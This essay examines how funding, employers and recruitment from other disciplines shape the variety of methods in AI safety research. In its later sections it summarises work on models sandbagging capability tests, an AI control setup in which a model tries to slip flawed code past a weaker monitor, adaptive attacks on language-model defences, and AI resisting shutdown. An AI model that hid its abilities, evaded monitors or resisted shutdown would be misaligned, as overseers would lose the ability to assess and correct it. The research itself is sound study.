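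Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how much each researcher's method favours its product. In their simulation of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, the company had to learn this by funding scientists and observing their results. It made half of its choices at random to avoid committing too early to scientists whose first results happened to be favourable. The company still disrupted agreement among the scientists, and when their methods varied a lot, it could lead them to the wrong conclusion.

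With an added funder that picked scientists at random, the company succeeded only when methods were more varied. This result somewhat supports grant lotteries, most of which exclude weak proposals before the draw. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a public funder could reliably ignore company-funded work, since researchers often don't disclose who paid them.

Both models make the strong assumptions that there is one right answer, that a company prefers the wrong one, and that scientists never improve their methods. In reality, the cardiologists eventually ran a trial that exposed the problem. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers copy productive researchers without asking whether their methods are good. The later model has no newcomers, but its company can afford to fund every scientist. Neither model includes anyone who notices a hazard that others have missed, so both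 leave out one of the main benefits of variety.

The same process could plausibly occur in AI safety. A company might prefer running a benchmark in an afternoon to spending two years studying how its model affects users, and might hire researchers who sincerely believe in benchmarks. Recruiting economists, security engineers and philosophers would then give the company more methods to choose from. The variety of methods would be better protected if some of these researchers' funders had no stake in the results.

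Regulation can limit this kind of selection, but it can also reduce the variety of methods. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market restrain industry's influence by limiting the diversity of research, while patents can give companies the money to select researchers. If an AI regulator required every company to use the same test, none could choose a more lenient one, but any hazard the test missed might go undetected at every company.

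### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the best available comparison of employers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at one institution, that institution received credit for half a paper.

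Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within that research, the companies focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as checking whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses and problems. They found such words in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these subjects. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

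| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did, but about factual and coding errors twice as often. This fits a commercial explanation, since errors annoy customers, whereas much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. For the last four subjects, the rates are similar and each company figure comes from only two to seven papers. No paper on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction or users who form relationships with a chatbot.

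Keyword counts are a crude measure of safety research. Only 26% of the medical papers, for instance, were about safety or reliability. The data also end in March 2025, and companies' priorities may have changed since.

Location explains little of this contrast, because all the universities and most of the companies are American. The employer may not cause it either. People who care about bias may choose university jobs, and companies may hire people who already prefer to work on alignment. Such recruitment would be an example of the selection that Holman and Bruner describe. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus partly to commercial motives and partly to a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes. They think this philosophy later spread to university centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, moving researchers from companies to universities might add less variety than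 the table suggests.

Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models what share of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems already in use. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35% and were similar for universities and companies. A lack of data may explain why academics, who have no product to protect, don't do more of this work. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models respond and what goes wrong. Without them, an economist in Nairobi and a security engineer in Berkeley both have to study models from outside, whatever methods they were trained in.

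Company research also has more influence. The five companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations, and Google DeepMind alone received 35%. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%, after allowing for subject. If newcomers learn from the most-cited work, company methods will spread much as the well-funded methods did in Holman and Bruner's model.

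The number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024 across much of the sample, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Secrecy could preserve some variety by keeping researchers from all copying the same results, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which approaches are overcrowded, as in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation.

### How few employers and funders there are

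An organisation that employs a large share of a field can narrow the field's methods without trying to. In the 2025 headcount described earlier, a few organisations have most of the technical safety jobs at major companies and in government, while jobs at universities and non-profits are spread much more widely.

The non-profits may be less independent than this suggests, since a count of employers does not show who pays them. Suppose ten non-profits of equal size each have a different donor. For errors that come from donors' preferences, the sum of squared shares in the earlier formula is 0.1. If one donor supports eight of them and two other donors support one each, the sum is 0.66. Donors' preferences then add more than six times as much variance to the field's average judgement, even though the ten organisations are the same. This would also be true if the ten were regional hubs on different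 continents.

A field that depends on one donor is also fragile. In 2022, the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded many organisations, researchers and media projects concerned with the long-term future. It closed after FTX went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the fund's grants had strengthened the communities around effective altruism and given their ideas more influence on how outsiders think about AI.

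A wider range of donors would not necessarily diversify researchers' incentives. A philosopher whose next job depends on journal articles may avoid slow or unfashionable projects even with a grant from a new foundation.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student still reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

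The student could live in any city with an internet connection. Ahmed and colleagues note that members of the community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A headcount would list three such people under different employers, even if they had learned about AI safety from the same books and websites. This may help explain why differences between employers were small in some of the surveys described earlier.

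The study deliberately describes only one community, so it cannot show that safety researchers are more alike than, say, climate scientists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the more specific criticism that safety researchers, by building their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, escaped academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Prize competitions could work for or against variety. A prize for a result that anyone can verify, such as breaking a safeguard, rewards whatever method succeeds, as in Kitcher's model. The winner of a prize for the best essay on AI risk depends on the judges, and if they belong to the same community as the entrants, the entrants have a reason to write what that community already finds persuasive.

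The code of conduct in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, would change several of these incentives. Besides openness about materials and methods, it would require researchers to:

- **Invite attack.** For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.
- **Report failures.** They would publish negative results alongside successes.
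- **Disclose funding.** They would name their funders and any conflicts of interest.
- **Reward critics.** The field would give career credit to people who find flaws.

Career credit would partly correct the priority rule's neglect of replication, and disclosure would let public funders discount company-funded output. But the code mostly governs research that people have already chosen to do. Holman and Bruner point out that a field could go wrong even if researchers followed integrity guidelines perfectly, because the company selects among honest methods. An independent team might catch such an error, but not if it used the same method.

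The pilot of ten papers also suggests that methods depend heavily on speciality. All four papers on adversarial testing or robustness reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack, but none of the six on interpretability or training with human feedback did. One person coded all ten papers, and a larger study is under way. If the pattern holds, adding an adversarial tester to an interpretability team would change the team's methods, even if they had all studied computer science in the same city.

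The code's most obvious weakness is that whoever adopts it first has to do extra work while competitors publish faster. The proposal acknowledges this and relies on institutions to solve it. Journals, funders and laboratories could make compliance a condition of support, although some of them have incentives to leave things as they are.

### The same few AI models

Researchers in different fields and countries may now use the same AI model as a research assistant. If a philosopher in London and a security engineer in Bangalore both ask it for weaknesses in a safety plan, they are likely to get similar lists.

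A shared AI assistant can make each researcher more accurate while making the field's average judgement less accurate. Suppose that 100 researchers make unrelated errors, all with the same variance. Each then starts to give a quarter of the weight in their judgements to one AI model, whose errors are unrelated to theirs and have the same variance. Each researcher's error variance falls by more than a third, because their own errors and the model's partly cancel out. But the model's errors are the same for everyone, so they don't cancel out across the field. The researchers' average judgement is now only as accurate as that of about 15 independent people, instead of 100. If half of them switched to a second model with unrelated errors, it would be as accurate as that of about 27.

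Real researchers already share errors, so they have less independence to lose than the hundred in this example. Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes, so adding a second model might help less. If the models became far more accurate than the researchers, relying on them could still improve the average.

In a small example of such dependence, Strauss and colleagues used a model made by OpenAI, one of the companies they were studying, to decide which papers counted as safety research. They also asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 which testing papers dealt with systems in use. Each model left many papers unclassified, and Claude put most of those in the pre-release category only when pressed. Using two models at least showed the researchers that the answer was uncertain.

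A shared model would narrow research more if it mostly recombined familiar ideas, because it would steer everyone who consulted it towards the same ones. Models used as judges also tend to favour their own output. If a funder used one to rank proposals, an unusual idea from an economist might lose to a conventional one that the model had helped to write.

A shared model might also help researchers find methods they would otherwise have missed. Progress on some problems is easy to measure, such as reducing how often a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. An AI agent can try many solutions to such a problem and score each one, so it may not need much originality to outperform an expert.

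Somebody must notice a new problem and work out how to measure it before an agent can score solutions. Laboratories using the same agent might also all find the same solution, even if it is better than earlier ones. Researchers could test this by giving one problem to several teams, some sharing a model and others using different ones, and comparing the quality and variety of their methods.

AI agents could have the same effect as the drug company's money. A researcher whose experiments an agent can run and score overnight will publish more than one who spends six months watching how people in Lagos use a chatbot. If newcomers copy the more productive researcher, work that agents can score will spread even if nobody thinks it is better. Funders could resist this by judging applicants on what they found instead of how much they produced, much as Holman and Bruner's public funder did when it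 ignored company-funded trials.

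## What economists, security engineers and philosophers have brought

An economist who could help an AI safety team must hear about the work, get through an application, learn the existing research and produce something other researchers use. The field can lose variety at each stage. Two programmes that began in 2022 aimed to recruit people who thought differently, and their organisers published frank accounts of what went wrong.

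PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a three-month fellowship that pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors from AI alignment. Refine, run by the AI safety company Conjecture, gave five people three months to develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. Both programmes evaluated themselves without a comparison group, so their accounts are better evidence of where recruits got stuck than of how much they achieved.

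### Outreach and selection

PIBBSS took 20 fellows in its first year. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics. There were also a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers listed nobody from computer security. They thought they had attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists well, but had done badly with theoretical social scientists, such as political theorists and institutional economists.

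Refine reached a narrower group of people. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, it advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists (a related online community devoted to better reasoning). The applicants were alike in many ways, and the organiser later wrote that there had been no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist.

Yet the participants did not come from the field's usual countries. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) notes that none was British or American; four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Refine scored 0 out of 5 against its own target. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working on an agenda, another had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed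 more training. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and few established researchers would have met such a demanding target. But the result is what one would expect if people who read the same websites tend to think alike wherever they grew up.

Refine's selection criteria ranked resourcefulness first, access to unusual ideas second and understanding of alignment third. Conjecture could rank understanding last because it expected that only people who already had some would apply. Four of the five participants had worked closely with the field or thought about the problem a great deal on their own.

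After its first year, PIBBSS planned to accept fewer people without graduate-level research experience and to be more careful about applicants with competing academic or professional obligations. It also wanted fellows who worked on present-day AI systems to know some machine learning already. Each change is reasonable, but together they disadvantage a mid-career economist who has never trained a model and still has to publish in economics journals.

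### Learning the field without absorbing it

Newcomers need to know enough to avoid repeating old work, but they can absorb the field's assumptions as they learn. Conjecture designed its Refine program around this problem. It argued that established researchers who act as mentors pass on their own picture of alignment, which makes it hard for newcomers to explore very different approaches. Refine instead had one generalist mentor, who was supposed to see the merits and faults of almost any idea. Participants spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks proposing ideas and getting feedback.

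Even so, the preparatory reading consisted of five posts by well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Afterwards the organiser wished the programme had taught more of the existing field. Conjecture concluded that if participants had been given a quick overview of current research and early practice at finding flaws in it, the mentor would have had much less work translating their ideas into terms relevant to alignment.

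PIBBSS fellows spent six weeks reading about AI risk before they started. Slightly more than half of their projects addressed conceptual questions, such as what makes something an agent, and about half of those made progress. PIBBSS attributes this progress partly to shared vocabulary, since decision theorists and alignment researchers already ask similar questions.

About five other projects tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to how developers train current AI systems. Their results were more uneven, and the successful ones tended to involve fellows who already knew machine learning. With so few projects, this could be chance. If it isn't, newcomers contribute most easily where their discipline already resembles the field, which is probably where they add the least variety.

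### Getting ideas to other researchers

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. But much of the progress hadn't reached other researchers by the end of the summer. The organisers suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for something like a journal paper when a forum post would have started the discussion sooner.

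That delay is a drawback if the goal is to inform alignment researchers quickly. But a journal article can reach economists or lawyers who would never read the forum, and some of them may then start working on the problem.

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026, had the opposite worry. They argue that funders and short training programmes reward quick, easily understood results, which pushes newcomers towards smaller problems they can solve with borrowed methods. They told their 30 participants, most of whom had a background in science or engineering, that nobody would judge them on output. The participants didn't believe this at first and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

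### What later fellowships produced

In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows, who averaged about three more years of research experience than the first group. Most again studied natural systems. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, still thought researchers could learn from social systems, but had made more progress with neuroscientists and evolutionary theorists.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, asked how accident law could make AI companies take more care. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This incentive fails if a catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay, or would leave nobody to sue. Weil's paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it wasn't careless, together with punitive damages after smaller accidents.

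Suppose an AI system causes an accident that had a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage, none of it collectable. The expected uncollectable loss is $100 million, so a court would add that amount to what the company owes for the actual damage. The company would then have to take the larger risk into account before any catastrophe happened. PIBBSS reports that safety researchers received the paper well and that Vox covered it, but courts or legislatures would have to adopt the idea before it could change companies' behaviour.

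Some contributions from other fields were less useful. Nora and Dusan quote a 2023 fellow who learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to AI and that some may be useless for interpretability. The partial resemblance between artificial networks and brains makes such borrowing tempting. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* criticises PIBBSS more generally for relying too much on analogies with unrelated sciences and too little on disciplines that apply directly to AI, such as control theory and network theory.

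Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, describes what a system must remember about the past in order to predict the future. In 2024 Shai and colleagues used it to predict a geometric pattern inside small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and found the pattern. PIBBSS describes this as initial evidence that the theory can help interpretability. The theory did better than a loose comparison with the brain because researchers could use it to make a precise prediction that could have been wrong.

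PIBBSS has also moved closer to the rest of the field. Fellows could choose whether to work from its Prague office in 2022, all spent six weeks there in 2023, and spent three months in a London office shared with other AI safety researchers in 2024. PIBBSS reported more publishable results, more work on present-day AI systems and better integration with the safety community. It acknowledged, however, that it needed to restore the balance of research directions, because it considers that balance the programme's usual strength.

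Assimilation could explain both changes, but so could selecting more senior fellows. One mentor praised a project as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is a good result for a newcomer, but the ranking measures how well they did work the field was already doing.

PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence. For a fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, it sought about 20 researchers from fields including mathematics, linguistics, political and economic theory, and the humanities. When it invited applications, it had more than 73 alumni, some of whom had gone on to AI companies, government or universities.

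### The call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell identified the shortage of social scientists in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), three years before the first PIBBSS fellowship. They argued that machine-learning expertise was not enough to test alignment methods. Developers planned to ask people what they wanted and train AI on the answers, but those answers can be unreliable. For example, people may judge an action differently depending on whether the question contains the word "morally".

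In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. In 2019 models were too weak for a realistic test, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judges. These experiments would need no machine learning, but someone had to know how to design studies of human reasoning, so OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to run them.

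OpenAI later held debates between people. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem that these experiments had exposed before models could debate well. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and an honest opponent might know that the conclusion was false without being able to find the faulty step. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed a partial solution based on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard it is to solve different problems.

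The call doesn't seem to have changed the field's habits much. In the 2026 survey of safety and ethics researchers described earlier, technical researchers were more likely than others to have held back from studying people.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers from many disciplines, with an initial £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment projects in the previous year.

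The Alignment Project fund tried to reach newcomers by starting from their own subjects. Its *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to go directly to the ones they know, so an economist can begin with incentives and a complexity theorist with proofs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* reports that the institute also chose topics it thought safety researchers underrated.

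UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7%. The funded projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Brooks (2026) reported in February, in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, that four of them were Canadian. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced that the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak had received a grant to study misalignment and trust between people and AI.

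The choice of projects could still have reduced variety. Of the seven expert advisers the Alignment Project names, at least four are computer scientists, one is a professor of psychology and neural science, and none is listed as an economist. Shortlisted applicants also refined their plans with the institute's staff, which probably made the projects more relevant but may have made them more alike. Several AI companies contribute to the fund, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, so it is only partly independent of the commercial incentives discussed earlier.

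Unlike a fellowship, the fund lets economists keep their university posts and colleagues. This makes them less likely to assimilate, though they may learn less about AI. It will be hard to compare the two approaches soon because most of the projects are recent. UK AISI had promised another round for summer 2026, but the Alignment Project later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. UK AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

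### Economists: incomplete contracts

One of the fund's first results builds on an older contribution from economics. When an AI system did something harmful to earn its reward, alignment researchers had often treated this as a design error that a better-specified reward would have avoided. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared specifying a reward with writing a contract.

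Economists generally assume that no contract can cover every situation. A builder's contract may not mention what to do if workers find a Roman mosaic under the garden, but courts, customs and the builder's reputation help to fill the gap. An AI system with an incomplete reward has no similar help unless someone provides it. So besides improving the reward, the designer must give the system ways to handle what the reward leaves out, such as learning social norms or accepting correction.

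Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the danger mathematically in 2020. As *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) summarises their result, they found conditions under which optimising an incomplete measure makes people worse off. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an AI system divides 100 units of effort between speed, x, and privacy, y, and that its users value the result at √x + √y. The designer rewards only speed:

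| Effort on speed | Effort on privacy | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Users benefit at first as the system gets better at earning its reward. A designer who stopped testing at 50 units would conclude that the reward worked well, but a more capable system would keep taking effort away from privacy until no effort went to it.

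The idea has been slow to influence developers. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) forecasts with medium confidence that contract theory and social choice theory will enter AI alignment practice between 2026 and 2030. If so, the idea will have taken at least seven years to get from the 2019 paper into regular use.

### Economists: AI systems that hide what they can do

Bergemann and Morris, two of the best-known theorists of mechanism design, received one of the fund's grants. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules for people who have private information and their own aims. An auctioneer, for example, can raise money without knowing what each bidder would pay. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

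Their main assumption is that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one. A model that can write working malware may deliberately fail a test of that skill (researchers call this sandbagging), but a model without the skill cannot pass. The developer tests the model, then decides which actions to permit.

Whether testing helps depends on how ability and alignment go together:

- **More capable models are better aligned.** The developer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities, and less capable models can't imitate them. In the simplified model, the developer does as well as if it had known each system's abilities and aims from the start.
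- **More capable models are worse aligned.** The developer wants to restrict them more, so they pretend to be weak. Asking them to reveal their abilities achieves nothing, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions.

AI companies often decide how widely to release a model based on what it can do in tests. The result challenges this approach because it identifies a case in which the model has a strong incentive to fail those tests. In practice, nobody knows which case applies to a new model.

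Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised. Each system behaves as though it has stable preferences, and harm depends only on how far its action is from the ideal one. In another example, the developer can get several AI systems to behave as it wishes by scoring their reports about one another, but only if rewards cost nothing and can be arbitrarily large, and the systems hold suitably different beliefs about one another.

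The paper dates from September 2026, so it has had little time to affect how companies test models. Economists cited it the following month in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026).

### Economists: how fast AI could improve itself

Economists also gave the field a way to analyse the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster. People had argued about this for decades, mainly in words. Growth economists had studied a similar loop, in which discoveries make a society richer, which lets it pay for more research. A model that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s can be adapted to AI.

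Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If the hardware stays the same, doubling A allows twice as many AI researchers to run at once. The rate of progress is then:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × A^λ = c × A^(φ + λ)

Here c is a constant. The exponent φ is higher when past discoveries make new ones easier, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before.

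If φ + λ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about ten and a half months. Efficiency would grow without bound within eight years, although in practice it would hit a physical limit first. If φ + λ is 0.8, the second doubling takes nearly 14 months and each later one takes longer still. People who had disagreed about whether an explosion was plausible could now try to estimate whether φ + λ was above or below 1.

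The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones also objected in 2017 that tasks which are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth. If experiments that can't be sped up take a tenth of the time spent on AI research, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. This reasoning may help explain why economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected less growth from rapid AI progress than AI experts did.

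People who weren't academic economists did some of this work. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used growth models in widely read reports on AI in 2021 and 2023. Researchers can sometimes learn another discipline's tools from its papers, but their field then has fewer people who know where those tools tend to fail.

### Security engineers: assuming an intelligent attacker

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a method by its average score on a fixed test. In the 2010s many of them took much the same approach to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. They tried existing attacks on a new defence and published it if the attacks failed.

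Security engineers assume that attackers will study a defence and adapt to it. Before testing anything, they write a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what the attackers know and what they can do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner applied this approach to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks used to find a model's weak points, without removing the weak points. The three researchers adapted their attacks to those seven defences and defeated six completely and one partially.

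Security researchers followed this with guidelines for testing defences, and many reviewers began to expect adaptive attacks. But the lesson did not carry over well to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 recent defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack, but attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The field had known about the method for seven years, but designing a new attack takes time and skill, and a researcher who does it well may end up with no defence to publish.

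Threat modelling also influenced AI control, the study of whether safeguards would work even if a model were trying to defeat them. Most earlier alignment research was about how to make a model trustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, instead treated the model as a possible adversary.

In their 2023 experiments, the researchers had a powerful model write computer programs, and it sometimes tried to hide a flaw in them. A weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each program looked. People could check only a limited number of programs, so they checked the most suspicious ones. The researchers also acted as the attacker, looking for the strategy most likely to get a flaw through. They already belonged to the Berkeley safety community, and they developed this new method without opening a new office or recruiting much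 from the security industry.

### Philosophers: examining assumptions and shaping character

Philosophers have helped correct an idea that the field borrowed from economics and decision theory. Alignment researchers often argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Such an AI would usually resist being switched off, since that would stop it from achieving more.

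The argument depends on completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome with £10 to the same holiday without the money, but has no settled preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. It might swap Rome with £10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome without the £10, and so lose £10 for nothing. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this without completing its preferences, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

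Thornley then used incomplete preferences to design AI that would accept being switched off. An agent with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time has no reason to give anything up to stay on. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, and reduced the reward each time an agent repeated the same run length. The agents learned to choose the length more or less at random while still collecting coins effectively. Conceptual analysis had led to a method that engineers could test, though this test used agents far simpler than modern AI systems.

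Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses philosophical analysis to divide the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened. The original figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The breakdown matters more than the exact number because it lets critics identify the step they reject. However, slightly underestimating all six probabilities can make the total much too low.

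Askell, who trained as a philosopher, later joined Anthropic and led its work on the character of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) argued that a good model needs traits such as curiosity, honesty and open-mindedness as well as the ability to avoid harmful answers, which had often been developers' main concern. To train these traits, the company had Claude write messages to which a trait was relevant, produce several replies to each and rank the replies by how well they fitted the trait. It then used the rankings to train the model further.

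In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, with Askell as its main author. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, but the new one explains the reasons behind them so that the model can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. It is hard to say how much safer this has made the models, because Anthropic changed many other parts of their training over the same period. Carlsmith, who contributed to the constitution, now works at Anthropic too, so two of the philosophers with the most direct influence on AI systems have the same employer.

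## What new regional hubs have brought

Most organised AI safety centres outside the established cities are only a few years old, so there is less evidence of what they have contributed than there is for the fellowships and grants that brought in economists, engineers and philosophers. The main argument for expecting new perspectives from them comes from some philosophers of science, who have argued since the 1980s that people's position in society affects which questions they ask and which assumptions they notice.

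### The argument from social position

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) tries to explain why feminist researchers had found widespread bias in favour of men in biology and the social sciences, even though many of the scientists responsible had followed accepted methods. Harding argues that these methods are good at exposing one scientist's bias, because colleagues who don't share it can point it out, but offer no systematic way to expose an assumption that almost the whole community holds. Whether anyone challenges such an assumption is therefore a matter of luck.

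Harding's remedy is to begin research from the lives of people with little power. The sociologist Dorothy Smith, for example, pointed out that women did most of the work of caring for people and homes, which left men in senior positions free to think about abstract matters. The better the women did this work, the less the men noticed it was work. A sociologist who started from these women's daily lives would ask why society divided the work this way and how that affected the economy. Harding calls such lives a starting point for everyone's research, and men could ask these questions too, but they had less reason to think of them.

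Something similar could happen in AI safety. Suppose a team in California counts a model as successful when it declines to answer a medical question and tells the user to see a doctor. For a nurse in a rural Kenyan clinic, a day's journey from the nearest doctor, that reply might be more dangerous than an answer. The team's tests would not reveal this because they score every refusal as safe.

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino explains how shared assumptions get into careful research. Evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, so the same data can support a different hypothesis if the assumptions change. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, gives an example from the 1970s, when some researchers explained human evolution mainly by men's hunting and others mainly by women's gathering. Neither view followed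 from the evidence alone, and each side assumed that one sex had driven the development of the species.

Longino holds that criticism from people with other points of view protects against this. Such criticism requires public venues, a community that changes its beliefs in response, shared standards, and equal intellectual authority for everyone qualified to take part. A new hub can provide critics, but it can't ensure that others listen to them. An organiser in Nigeria reports that when people hear about AI safety work there, they usually pause politely, as if wondering whether it really is AI safety.

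Philosophers disagree about which differences between critics matter. Longino emphasises a range of values and viewpoints, whereas Harding and other standpoint theorists emphasise a range of social positions. Intemann (2010), in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory*, argues for combining the two. As Rolin explains, information about how a society works is spread unevenly across classes, occupations and ethnic groups, so researchers who all come from one position will lack some of it.

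*Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) contains the best historical example for supporters of hubs. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch identified and eventually explained phenomena that European and American economics had left unexplained, because he had both the ability and the interest to collect data on Argentina. Prebisch was himself an economist, so the correction did not require recruiting from another discipline. Jeong also notes that a group can easily vary its members' training and methods without changing their social backgrounds, but that only people with a particular background bring some assumptions to light. If that is right, hiring economists and security engineers in San Francisco would still leave some assumptions unnoticed.

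### Whether insight follows geography

Living somewhere does not automatically give a person this kind of insight. In *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, Milanovich (2025) distinguishes a social location, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people reach only by examining how their circumstances have shaped their beliefs. For example, a borrower in Nairobi who is repeatedly rejected by a loan app may conclude that they are bad with money. They might have to talk to other borrowers to discover that the app penalises everyone in their neighbourhood.

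People in different places can also share a social location. Milanovich points out that people who work overnight in Seattle and Kansas City face many of the same problems, such as a shortage of coffee shops open at midnight. Similarly, a machine-learning graduate in Nairobi may have more in common with one in London than with the night guard in their own building.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects to the idea that people must achieve a standpoint, because whoever decides what counts as an achievement may favour people who agree with them. Bright would instead define a marginalised group's standpoint as the view that would win a vote among the people affected. Milanovich replies that the most popular view may contain the distortions that inquiry is meant to uncover.

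If a regional hub's staff take local people seriously only after they have finished a standard course on AI safety, the staff will mostly hear what the course taught. If the staff instead only survey local opinion, they may collect beliefs that nobody has examined.

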